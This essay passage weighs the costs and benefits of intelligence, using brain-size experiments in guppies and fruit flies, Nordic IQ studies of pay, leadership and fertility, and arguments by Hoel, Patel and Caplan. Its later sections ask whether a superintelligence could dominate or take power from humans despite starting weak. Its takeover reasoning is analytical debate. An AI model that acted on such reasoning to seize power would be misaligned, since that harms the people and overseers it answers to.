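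In its simple form, the hypothesis predicts that mammals with larger brains have smaller guts. *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) tested this on 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After allowing for body size, it found no trade-off between the brain and the gut or any other organ that uses a lot of energy. Larger-brained species did have less fat. Fat itself uses little energy, but it is heavy to carry and makes an animal easier to catch. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that fat and brains are two ways of surviving a famine, since a clever animal can find other food. Humans have large brains and plenty of fat, perhaps because carrying the extra weight takes little energy when walking on two legs.

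A trade-off between brain and gut appears in some cold-blooded animals, including cichlid fish, frogs and toads, but there is little or no sign of it in birds, bats or primates. *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition* (Bezerra, Helle and colleagues, 2024) looked for a broader trade-off in 70 young women, using scans of their brains, organs and muscles. Its best estimate was that more investment in the brain meant less in the rest of the lean body, but the data were also consistent with no effect. The study had to leave out the gut because it moves during a scan.

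Perhaps humans didn't have to cut anything by much, because they got more energy from food. Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues (2024), in *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans’ unique metabolism*, conclude that humans evolved exceptionally high energy use at rest and when active, while other primates have to use less for one to use more for the other. Humans use up to 800 kilocalories a day more than other great apes, which is twice what the whole brain needs. Hunting and gathering brought in enough food to supply this energy.

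Many biologists now prefer a broader hypothesis, in which an animal can meet the energy needs of a larger brain by taking in more energy, using less elsewhere, or both. This flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to refute, but it predicts that brains will be small where the food supply is unreliable. The evidence mostly fits. Across 1,104 mammal species, those that hibernate have smaller brains for their size than those that don't. Among birds, species that migrate further have smaller brains, and some fast-flying bats have evolved smaller brains than their ancestors had. Mammals have larger brains where fathers reliably help to raise the young. Heldstab and colleagues conclude that selection favours a larger brain only if it helps the animal obtain more energy than the brain uses, or improves survival or reproduction enough to make up for the lost energy.

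### Breeding guppies for larger and smaller brains

Comparisons between species can't easily show that a larger brain causes the benefits or the costs, because species differ in many other ways. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden therefore bred guppies, small tropical fish, for brain size.

The researchers started with three separate groups of 75 pairs, descended from wild fish from Trinidad. They couldn't weigh the brain of a live guppy, so they let each pair produce at least two broods, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They scored each brain by comparing its weight with the usual weight for a fish of that length, then added the two parents' scores. In each group, the young of the highest-scoring pairs founded a large-brained line, and the young of the lowest-scoring pairs founded a small-brained line. The researchers repeated this in every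 generation and never mated full siblings. With three lines of each kind, they could check that a difference hadn't arisen by chance in just one line.

After two generations, the large-brained lines had brains 9% larger for their body size. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reports that the large-brained females did better on a learning test, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) reports that the guts were 8% smaller in females and 20% smaller in males. National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal costs of big brains* reports that the large-brained fish had 19% fewer young. Aiello, who welcomed the experiment, told National Geographic that she was "a bit concerned with extending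 the conclusion beyond guppies".

Brain size changed quickly, and genes accounted for about 63% of its variation among these guppies, so the population already had the genes for larger brains. If larger brains had led to more descendants in Trinidad's streams, selection would probably have spread those genes long before the experiment. Wild guppies are therefore probably close to the point where a slightly larger brain would harm reproduction about as much as it helped, as the marginal rule predicts.

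### What the learning test showed

In the learning test, each female lived alone in a tank with a card on each side, one showing two symbols and the other four. The researchers put food only on the side with the number they were training her to choose. Later they showed her the cards without food and recorded which side she swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about six times in a thousand.

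Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, doubted that this was evidence of better thinking. Small-brained fish might not have eaten during the training, and so had no chance to connect the symbols with food. Large-brained fish might have been hungrier, might have liked groups of four from the start, or might have found the symbols easier to notice.

Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish got no other food and that every fish ate every day. They also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no clear difference in their preferences. Their point about food seems convincing, but the one about preferences is weaker. Chance would produce a difference as large as the one among the untrained fish about one time in five, which is too often to count as evidence of a preference but doesn't rule one out.

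Another problem was that the symbols' relative sizes changed between training and the test. During training, each symbol on the four-symbol card was half the size of each symbol on the two-symbol card, so that both cards had the same total area of symbols. In the test, all the symbols were the same size, so a fish that had learned to look for small symbols couldn't have used what it had learned. Kotrschal and colleagues answer that this could hide a difference between the lines but couldn't explain one. I don't think this follows, since large- and small-brained fish might have learned equally well but paid attention to different features.

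Later tests gave mixed results. Males had been hard to motivate with food, so *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) used access to a female as the reward at the end of a maze. The large-brained males learned the route faster. By the fifth generation, the large-brained lines had brains about 15% larger, with about 12% more neurons. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and found that brain size did not predict which strategies the fish used to learn.

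Guppies also do well on some tests whichever line they come from. In one test of self-control, food sits inside a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the open end instead of bumping into the side. According to *Inhibitory control in teleost fish*, guppies did about as well as most of the mammals and birds tested, and only monkeys and apes clearly did better. A larger brain probably helps guppies with some kinds of learning, but the advantage is modest and doesn't extend to everything.

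### Whether the larger brain was worth its cost

A learning test doesn't show whether the extra learning is useful to a guppy. For *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues built six artificial streams with shallow refuges and put 800 adult guppies in each, split equally by sex and brain size. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week for about three months.

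At the end of the predator experiment, 50.2% of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 43.6% of the small-brained females. Males survived at about the same rate, 38.3% of the large-brained and 40.0% of the small-brained. The large-brained males may have been easier to see. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) found that large-brained males had orange spots about 12% larger and a shiny area about 32% larger. Females like bright males, so the large-brained males might have gained mates instead of safety, but the predator experiment counted only survivors.

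The females with larger brains were harder for the cichlid to catch, but it kept eating guppies, and their larger brains gave them no useful power over it.

The experiment probably also understates the costs. The researchers fed the fish almost as much as they could eat, so a small gut was less of a handicap than it would be in a stream with little food. The fish were adults, and some of the costs come earlier in life. Kotrschal and colleagues raised 66 young guppies for ten weeks and found that large-brained females grew more slowly, although they were no different in size by age two. Slow growth can be dangerous because a guppy's survival depends heavily on its size.

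The same researchers looked for ways large-brained fish might make up for their smaller guts. They found no significant difference in how much the fish ate or how well they digested their food. But large-brained females ate about 47 pellets per meal and small-brained females about 37, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference in appetite. The digestion test had only 12 measurements.

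By a rough estimate, large-brained females would leave about as many young over their lives as small-brained ones. If females in each group died at a constant weekly rate, the survival figures imply that a large-brained female would live about 20% longer. If she also had 19% fewer young per brood, she would leave 1.20 × 0.81, or about 0.97 times as many young. The uncertainty in both figures is much larger than the 3% difference, and the estimate leaves out slow growth, so I wouldn't conclude from it that small-brained females leave more young. With scarcer food, large-brained females would do worse, and with more predators they might do better.

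If the balance depends on local conditions, brain size should differ from stream to stream. In *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations*, Reyes, Bittar and colleagues (2022) compared 18 populations in Colombia and found that relative brain size did vary with the kind of water and the number of predator species, though the effects differed between males and females. The proportions of different brain regions also varied in the wild fish, unlike in the laboratory lines, so selection in nature may enlarge only the parts whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

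### Fruit flies bred to learn

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning ability, which avoids the argument over what brain size measures. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002), they offered females two fruit jellies to lay eggs on, one made bitter with quinine. Some hours later they offered both jellies again without the quinine, and raised only the eggs then laid on the jelly that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter therefore left more descendants. From about the 15th generation, the flies were clearly better at avoiding the jelly that had been bitter, and they also did better with jellies that were new to them.

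This improvement also had drawbacks. Mery and Kawecki reported in 2003 that when food was short, larvae from the learning lines competed less well than larvae from ordinary lines. In 2008 Joep Burger, Kawecki and colleagues found that the good learners' lives were about 15% shorter. Flies that other researchers had bred for long life were up to 40% worse at learning.

Both having the ability to learn and using it seem to harm the flies. The larvae did worse when competing for food, even though they had no chance there to use what their parents had evolved to learn. In a separate experiment, Mery and Kawecki (2005) found that flies that had just formed a long-term memory died sooner without food and water. Like the guppy results, both experiments indicate that ordinary populations can evolve better learning quickly but don't because other things matter more.

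### Mayr and Sagan on the rarity of intelligence

In 1995 the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated whether to expect intelligent life on other planets. Mayr pointed out that perhaps 50 billion species have lived on Earth, but only one developed the kind of intelligence that leads to civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, have evolved at least 40 times, as we would expect of something that selection favours. He suggested that either selection doesn't favour high intelligence, since millions of species do fine without it, or high intelligence is extremely hard to acquire, partly because brains need so much energy.

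Sagan replied that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid, and that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. There might also be many routes to intelligence, so the chance that life takes at least one of them could be substantial even if each is unlikely.

Sagan's trend has some support. Heldstab and colleagues note that more recent vertebrate lineages tend to have larger brains than the lineages they came from. But other things are rarely equal. The guppies with larger brains had smaller guts and fewer young, and the bats and hibernators show that selection sometimes favours smaller brains. So we can't use Sagan's principle to predict whether selection will favour larger or smaller brains in any particular species.

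Mayr's count isn't conclusive either. Most of the 50 billion species were closely related to many others and inherited the same limits, so they weren't independent trials. Intelligence could also be of little use until a species has clever rivals.

*Does it pay to be clever?* (Freiberger, 2012) describes a simulation by Luke McNally, Sam Brown and Andrew Jackson in which simple artificial brains played a game against each other. Each player gained 6 points if both cooperated and 2 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater gained 7 and the cooperator 1. Brains that scored more had more offspring, minus a penalty for complexity. Selection for more complex brains was strongest when cooperation was beginning to spread, because a player could then gain by judging whom to trust and whom to cheat. The result depends on the penalty and game the researchers chose, but it shows that the benefit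 of intelligence can rise quickly once others have some too.

Mayr's explanations have very different implications for machines. If high intelligence brings little benefit, engineers may have little use for it, but if it is valuable and just hard for evolution to reach, they might get there by another route.

### Why evolution might not have produced a useful design

Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to tell such cases apart in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), a paper about improving humans with drugs and other interventions. For any suggested improvement, they ask why humans haven't already evolved it. If there is no good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer.

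The trade-offs of having a larger brain have changed. A brain that needed more food would have been dangerous for our ancestors in a famine, but many people now have more food than they need. Larger heads made birth more dangerous, but doctors can now perform caesareans.

Another is that our goals differ from what selection favours. Contraception is useful to many people, even though a gene for having no children would soon disappear.

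The last is that evolution couldn't produce the trait. It can't make bones out of titanium, and it can get stuck when every small change makes things worse. Their example is the appendix, which might become more prone to dangerous inflammation if it shrank further, so selection may keep it from disappearing. Evolution may also have had too little time to adapt to a recent change.

The guppies are a useful check on this test. Evolution could certainly have produced the larger brain, because breeders did so in two generations. But plentiful food had changed the trade-offs, and the breeders wanted large brains rather than many descendants. We should therefore expect the larger brains to last only as long as someone keeps feeding and selecting the fish. Human care doesn't generally favour large brains, though, and most domestic animals have smaller brains than their wild ancestors.

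All three answers seem to apply to machines. A computer doesn't have to grow inside its mother or survive a winter without food. Its owner doesn't need it to reproduce. Electronic circuits carry signals far faster than neurons do, and are well beyond anything evolution could build from cells. I think this removes most of the force of the argument from rarity.

Highly intelligent machines wouldn't necessarily be worth their cost. They don't need food, but someone has to pay for their chips and electricity. Most buyers also just want a particular job done, which can favour less intelligent machines.

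### Whether one ability must cost another

The guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts and fewer offspring. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks that minds also give up some abilities to gain others, and that this makes superintelligence impossible. Hoel's essay, first published in 2017 and later updated in The Intrinsic Perspective, starts from the "no free lunch" theorem. According to this theorem, a problem-solving method that does better than average on some problems does correspondingly worse on others.

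For example, imagine a place where each day is either sunny or rainy. One forecaster always predicts the same weather as today, and another always predicts the opposite. If we count every possible sequence of weather equally, every forecaster is right half the time. But in most real places, sunny days tend to follow sunny days, so the first forecaster does better. Its worse predictions, which offset this advantage, are only in imaginary places where the weather follows different patterns.

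Hoel recognises this limit and relies instead on the looser principle that adapting to one environment usually makes an organism less suited to others. No organism could withstand heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and also hunt better than a pack of orcas. Similarly, Hoel argues, no single brain could play perfect Go, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and plan to dominate the world. A mind fairly good at everything would lose to specialists at each task.

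One reader of the essay replied that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a limit beyond which every gain in one ability requires a loss in another, but humans could be far below it. Similarly, the speed of light is a limit, but machines can still be very fast by human standards. This seems right to me. Hoel's principle shows that no mind can be best at everything, but to dominate humans, a mind would only need to be better than them at whatever decides the contest.

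*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that human brains have to fit through a birth canal, run on little energy and keep a body alive among other people. Their neurons are already almost small enough for random misfiring to become a problem. A machine would face few of these limits, and its designers could give up abilities it didn't need, such as managing a metabolism. It might also switch between ways of thinking that interfere with each other in a human brain.

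The essay also points out that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, the opposite of what we would expect from Hoel's principle. I find this objection less convincing. People with big houses also tend to have expensive cars, even though each of them could have bought a bigger house by giving up the car. Similarly, some people may have better health or better genes for building a brain, which would help with every ability and hide the trade-offs between them.

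The development of AI is stronger evidence. In 2017 Hoel thought that specialists were replacing generalists, with one program to fly a plane and another to filter spam. Since then, general-purpose language models have taken over many tasks that used to need separate programs, including translation, summarising and writing code. In his update, Hoel accepts that single systems now do well across many tasks and expects AI with general abilities like a human's, but he still doubts that superintelligence is possible. So far, training on a wide range of material seems to have helped with individual tasks more often than it has hurt.

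Machines also have trade-offs, and the reply to Hoel doesn't show that these are small. A larger AI model generally needs more computing for each answer, so its operators have to decide which questions are worth the extra computing.

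## Whether people of lower intelligence do as well as others

Guppies bred for small brains probably leave about as many young as guppies bred for large ones. Many people suspect something similar of humans, because they know someone who struggled at school and now has a secure job, a happy marriage and three children.

The best evidence comes from the Nordic countries, whose armed forces tested the intelligence of most young men for decades. Researchers can link the scores to official records of pay, jobs and children. Hardly any women took the tests, so the results may not apply to women.

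### What a test score can predict

Intelligence tests set several kinds of problem. The Swedish army's test, described in *Are CEOs born leaders?* by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, covered reasoning, word meanings, technical understanding and imagining how a piece of metal would look when folded. People who do well on one part tend to do well on the others, so psychologists combine the parts into one score, which they treat as a rough measure of general intelligence. The tests don't measure charm, patience, courage or the ability to read other people's motives, all of which can help someone get what they want.

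A score only compares a person with others who took the test. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. On the usual IQ scale, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130. The Nordic armies used a scale from 1 to 9, on which 5 is average and each step is half a standard deviation.

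A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match. Most studies find a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 between IQ and income. If it is 0.3, people who are one standard deviation above average in IQ are typically 0.3 standard deviations above average in income, and differences in IQ account for 0.3 squared, or 9%, of the variation in income. The table shows what a correlation of 0.3 means for one person's prospects, assuming IQ and income rank both follow a bell curve.

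| IQ | Chance of being in the top half of earners | Chance of being in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 85 | 38% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 115 | 62% | 1.7% |
| 130 | 74% | 3.5% |

More than a third of people with an IQ of 85 earn more than the typical person, so it is easy to think of less intelligent people who do well. But someone with an IQ of 130 is about 30 times as likely as someone with an IQ of 70 to be among the top 1% of earners. The claim that less intelligent people do fine is much closer to true for ordinary success than for reaching the top.

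### Test scores and later pay

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the cognitive ability scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Average scores rose clearly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. Linköping University (2023) concluded in its press release that, in terms of intelligence, people with extraordinary wages are no more deserving than people who earn half as much.

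Finnish men don't fit this pattern. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) uses a sample of up to 336,000 men with a test score and complete earnings records from age 35 to 45. Average scores were about the same across the lowest 40% of earners, then rose, most steeply near the top. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö later found much the same in Norway. According to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners in the two countries scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1%. Some men with high scores earned very little, but almost none of the men with the lowest scores were among the top earners.

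Terviö could not explain why Sweden looks different. Part of the reason might be that the Finnish figures include business income, while the Swedish ones cover wages. Two larger datasets conflict with the levelling-off, so it may be peculiar to Sweden or to how the researchers measured pay. In any case, it concerns differences among well-paid men, who were well above average in intelligence even in the Swedish data. It doesn't suggest that men with low scores earn as much as others.

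The scores of low and high earners still overlap a lot. About a quarter of the Finnish men at the 10th percentile of earnings had higher scores than half of the men at the 80th percentile. The true link between scores and earnings is probably somewhat stronger than in these figures, because the Finnish army had scores for only 69% of the men in the bottom tenth of earners, compared with about 85% of those above the bottom third. The army exempted many men for medical reasons and some because of a criminal record.

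The men took the tests years before the researchers measured their pay, so high pay can't have caused high scores. But upbringing could have affected both. Adams and colleagues cite a twin study in which genes and surroundings that brothers share accounted for at least two thirds of the variation in the traits the Swedish army measured.

### Who runs companies and governments

Pay is only a rough guide to power, since a surgeon can earn more than a cabinet minister. Adams and colleagues therefore studied 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010. Among chief executives of large companies, with assets of at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), the median was in the top 17% of the population for intelligence, and fewer than a fifth were in the top 5%.

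A psychologist rated each conscript's maturity, energy and emotional stability. This rating predicted who would become a chief executive better than intelligence did, and intelligence predicted it better than height did. The three together still left most of the outcome unexplained. For every large-company chief executive, more than 100 male managers had a better combination of these traits than the median large-company chief executive but did not get such a job during the seven years studied.

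*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) is a similar study of Swedish politicians. The table gives the average scores for several groups. The average man scored 5.1 for intelligence and 5.3 for leadership, the study's term for the psychologist's rating.

| Group | Intelligence score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
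| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Unsuccessful council candidates | 5.5 | 5.5 | 286 |

Politicians at every level scored above average, and those in higher positions mostly scored higher. Family privilege alone doesn't explain this, because elected councillors also outscored their brothers. That gap was about 70% as large as the gap between councillors and the general population. The councillors' fathers also had incomes close to those of the general population.

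But the most intelligent groups were not the most powerful. Doctors had the highest scores and earned a third as much as the chief executives. Dal Bó and colleagues note that Swedes commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, although the mayors had slightly lower scores. The chief executives and politicians did relatively better on leadership. This comparison slightly understates the role of intelligence, because the psychologists saw each man's intelligence score before rating his leadership and only rated men who had scored at least 5.

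Few leaders are brilliant, but this is roughly what a moderate correlation between intelligence and success predicts, so it doesn't show that intelligence matters little. The median large-company chief executive is in the top 0.1% of the income distribution. If the correlation between IQ and income is 0.3, people with incomes that high should have an average IQ of about 115, close to the cutoff for the top 17%, about 114. People who are fairly clever and also energetic, well connected or lucky greatly outnumber brilliant people.

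### Death rates and very able children

People who score higher on intelligence tests also live longer. Calvin and colleagues (2011) combined 16 studies with a total of about 1.1 million people who had been tested when young. Each additional standard deviation in score was associated with a 24% lower risk of dying during the follow-up. At that rate, someone with an IQ of 85 is about 1.7 times as likely to die in a given period as someone of the same age with an IQ of 115.

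The family's social class explained very little of this difference, but allowing for people's own education reduced it by about half. More intelligent people may live longer partly because they get safer jobs, smoke less and follow medical advice more closely. Some illnesses in early life could also lower a child's score and shorten their life.

The benefits could still run out at some high level. Ordinary tests are poorly suited to checking this because the cleverest people get nearly every question right. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, in which American children of 12 or 13 took the SAT, a university entrance exam. Most participants were in the top 1% for their age, and the exam was hard enough to show large differences between them.

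Decades later, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and colleagues compared the top quarter of these children with the bottom quarter. The top quarter were more likely to have earned a doctorate, published scientific research and obtained a patent. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000. By age 38, 44% had a doctorate, compared with about 2% of Americans.

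Terviö cites a similar result from Finland, where about 7% of the men with the highest score in a test with abstract figures became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. So the benefit of more intelligence for science and invention doesn't seem to level off within the human range, though the benefit for wages in Sweden may. However, doctorates and patents are not the same as power, and the children with the highest scores may also have had the most encouragement.

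### Who has more children

In evolutionary terms, doing well means leaving more descendants, not earning more. A reader commenting on Econlib (2013) argued that average intelligence is evidently the best level for our environment, and that people with high IQs have fewer children and are no happier. Most older studies found that more intelligent people had fewer children, but these studies relied mainly on surveys and school classes, which tend to miss people with very low scores.

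*Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967* (Kolk and Barclay, 2019) avoided this problem by using official records for 779,146 men who lived to at least 45. The men who scored lowest on the army's intelligence test had an average of 1.41 children, while the groups above the median had 1.87 to 1.89. The army excused about 2% of men from the test, probably because of disabilities, and these men averaged 1.0. The difference was larger in comparisons between brothers, where the lowest-scoring men had 0.56 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100 and the highest-scoring men had 0.09 more.

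The returns to higher scores seem to diminish sharply. Men with average scores had many more children than men with the lowest scores, but almost the same number as men with the top scores. The men with the lowest scores had fewer children mainly because many had none. Kolk and Barclay suggest that poor health and difficulty in finding or keeping a partner may be partly why.

*Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2023) found a similar pattern among 953,692 Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981. Men with high scores became fathers later but ended up with more children. Low-scoring men were more likely to be childless, but those who had at least two children were more likely than other fathers to have another. If every child inherited its father's score exactly, the next generation would score about half an IQ point higher. The pattern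 hardly changed over three decades, even as men at all score levels began to have fewer children.

Less intelligent men in these two countries therefore have fewer children than others, and so do worse in terms of natural selection, but men of average intelligence have nearly as many as the most intelligent. The pattern may well be different for women, since other studies have mostly found that women with higher scores have fewer children, and that the difference is larger than for men.

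### What genes can and can't show

Gene variants can provide evidence about both sexes, and about people who died long before intelligence tests existed. Thousands of common variants are each very weakly correlated with how long people stay at school. Researchers combine them into a gene score, which is higher in people who carry more of the variants linked to longer schooling.

Kong, Frigge and colleagues, in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated this score for 109,120 Icelanders. People with high scores had fewer children, mainly because they had them later. The link was stronger for women, and it held among people with the same amount of schooling. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. Kong and colleagues think the full genetic decline could be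 two or three times faster, because the score includes only some of the relevant genes.

The Icelandic result would imply a loss of about 0.3 IQ points per decade, while Bratsberg and Rogeberg's figure for Norwegian men implies a gain of about 0.17. Differences between men and women could explain part of this conflict. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* lists studies from several countries in which education and number of children had opposite relationships in men and women. But it also describes an American study in which the genes linked to schooling reduced the number of children only in men. The genes linked to schooling are also not the same as genes for intelligence, and some of them may make people more patient or more inclined to delay starting a family.

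Gene scores may also partly reflect a child's upbringing. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* describes a study of 1,095 children and both their parents. Children whose gene score was one standard deviation higher did 0.34 standard deviations better at school at age 16. When the researchers allowed for the parents' gene scores, this fell to 0.22. About a third of the apparent effect of the children's genes may come from their families, since parents with higher scores may read to their children more or live near better schools.

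Changes in average scores over time can also mislead. In a British sample of 409,629 people, several gene scores rose or fell by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* notes that emigration, or differences in who volunteered for the study, could produce such changes without natural selection.

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, tried to rule out migration by looking for genetic variants that became steadily more or less common over thousands of years. According to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, they found from nearly 16,000 ancient genomes that selection had acted on hundreds of genes in the last 10,000 years. Variants that are now associated with higher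 intelligence scores, higher household income and longer schooling became more common.

This might mean that farming societies rewarded intelligence. But an earlier version of the work, *Pervasive findings of directional selection*, cautions that researchers measured these traits, such as education, in modern industrial societies, so we don't know which traits helped people in the past. The same variants might have protected people from a disease or made them less likely to develop schizophrenia, and selection also acted against variants linked to schizophrenia. A gene score built from people alive today may also work badly for people who lived 8,000 years ago.

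If both results are right, selection in and around Europe favoured these variants for thousands of years and then began to disfavour them, at least in Iceland. The results are compatible, because long schooling and reliable contraception have changed how the variants affect the number of children people have. Either way, a change of a fraction of an IQ point per decade is much slower than the changes engineers can make to a machine.

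### Whether power comes from intelligence or from trust

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on technology and history, argued in May 2026 that people who worry about superintelligence tend to confuse intelligence with power. He says that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people aren't exceptionally intelligent, and physicists don't run the world. Patel suggests that skill with abstract ideas may correlate with extreme power even less than height does.

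Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. Patel therefore doubts that making AI models better at work such as coding will give them much power, and expects automated firms to matter more than a single brilliant machine.

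The Swedish evidence partly supports this. Doctors and economists score higher than mayors and have much less authority. But the politicians still scored well above average, and intelligence mattered more than height among chief executives. One reader of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. That seems very unlikely, which suggests that a certain amount of intelligence is necessary for power, though far from sufficient.

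By definition, a superintelligence would also be better than humans at judging whom to trust, making promises that people believe and knowing which official to persuade. Patel's argument is a good reason not to fear a machine that is brilliant only at physics, but a weaker one when the machine is also better at politics than any politician. Even that machine would need people to accept its authority, or a way to do without people.

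Patel also argues that intelligence mainly benefits groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who thinks that people in more intelligent societies save more and cooperate better, so a country's average IQ matters far more for its people's incomes than their own IQs do.

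The data behind comparisons between countries are poor. The best-known figures come from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, whose 2002 book had test results for only 81 of 185 countries and estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Wicherts and colleagues (2010) found that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many studies in which Africans scored higher. Including those studies raised the average IQ for sub-Saharan Africa from under 70 to about 80. The demographer Rebecca Sear argues that later versions are still unfit for use because many national figures come from small or unrepresentative samples.

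International school tests use much better samples, and pupils in richer countries tend to score higher. But wealth also pays for schools, food and medicine, which raise test scores. In many rich countries, average IQ rose by about three points per decade during much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. So we can't tell from these comparisons how much intelligence makes countries richer and how much wealth raises test scores.

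Patel's point doesn't really depend on a ranking of countries. Steam engines enriched many people who could never have invented one, and Trevithick received hardly any of the profit. If the benefits of intelligence go largely to other people, studies of individual pay will underestimate how much power intelligence brings to a group with a lot of it. Many intelligent machines working together could be such a group, so the argument is less reassuring than it seems.

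### The range of human intelligence is narrow

All these studies might lead us to underestimate the importance of intelligence, because they compare only humans, whose brains have the same design and nearly the same size. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball player is best, because nearly all of them are tall, and someone who looked only at professionals might conclude that height hardly matters in basketball.

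A simple case shows the size of this effect. Suppose IQ and income have a correlation of 0.3. Now imagine a population in which intelligence varies ten times as much, while luck, family and personality vary as much as before. If each extra unit of intelligence still adds the same amount to income, the correlation rises to 0.95. Intelligence would then account for about 90% of the variance in income.

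The weak point is the assumption that each unit keeps adding the same amount. If the levelling-off among Swedish earners is real and continues, the correlation would rise much less. The figures on patents and doctorates suggest that in at least some kinds of work the benefit continues to the top of the human range, but studies of people can't show what happens beyond it.

A different objection is that nothing can get far beyond the human range. In the Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan noted that clever people don't become cleverer over time, even when they spend their lives studying intelligence. He also expects any process of self-improvement to eventually slow down and stop.

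One commenter replied that people can't rewrite their own brains, whereas programmers can already change software. The differences between people also suggest how much further intelligence could go. Many gene variants raise intelligence slightly, and nobody has all of them. A person who did would be much more intelligent than anyone so far, without needing a new kind of brain. This assumes that the effects keep adding up and that the variants don't interfere with one another, which nobody has tested. Still, Caplan's point about slowing down and Hoel's about trade-offs both leave open the possibility that the limit is far above the human level.

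### Living on other people's inventions

People with low scores also benefit from the intelligence of others. Someone who couldn't explain how a vaccine works is just as immune after receiving one. The Swedish men with the lowest scores had free schools, hospitals, clean water and an income if they lost their jobs. The scores of doctors, judges and politicians suggest that people with higher scores designed and ran most of these services. Without these services, the men with low scores would probably have fared much worse.

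Everyone depends to some extent on what others have worked out, as the deaths of Franklin and his men showed. But schools, hospitals and other services exist to benefit the people who use them, and a rival from outside the society would not have that reason to provide them.

The law also protects people with low scores. They can vote and own property, and nobody may take their home just because they are smarter. These rights depend on other people's willingness to respect them. Between 1935 and 1975, Swedish doctors sterilised about 63,000 people under laws that parliament had passed. Many agreed only under pressure, and officials had classed some as feeble-minded. Most had homes and enough to eat, so they were doing well by that standard, but other people decided whether they could have children.

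Sweden ended this policy because enough people came to think it was wrong, and the people it had harmed were fellow citizens who could speak for themselves. Humans facing a superintelligence might also do fine if it cared about them or had to obey their laws. The success of less intelligent people in Sweden is evidence that such arrangements can work between humans, but it is very weak evidence about whether a machine would accept them.

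## Whether the cleverer side wins from a weak position: chess odds and the Spanish conquests

A new superintelligence would probably have no money, land or legal rights, and people would own the computers it ran on. Greater intelligence might decide a contest between rivals who start level but be of little use to a rival who starts far behind.

Chess lets us measure how large a handicap better play can overcome, because computers now far outplay every human and can start with fewer pieces. The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are a much less exact comparison, but they took place without agreed rules.

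### Rating points and missing pieces

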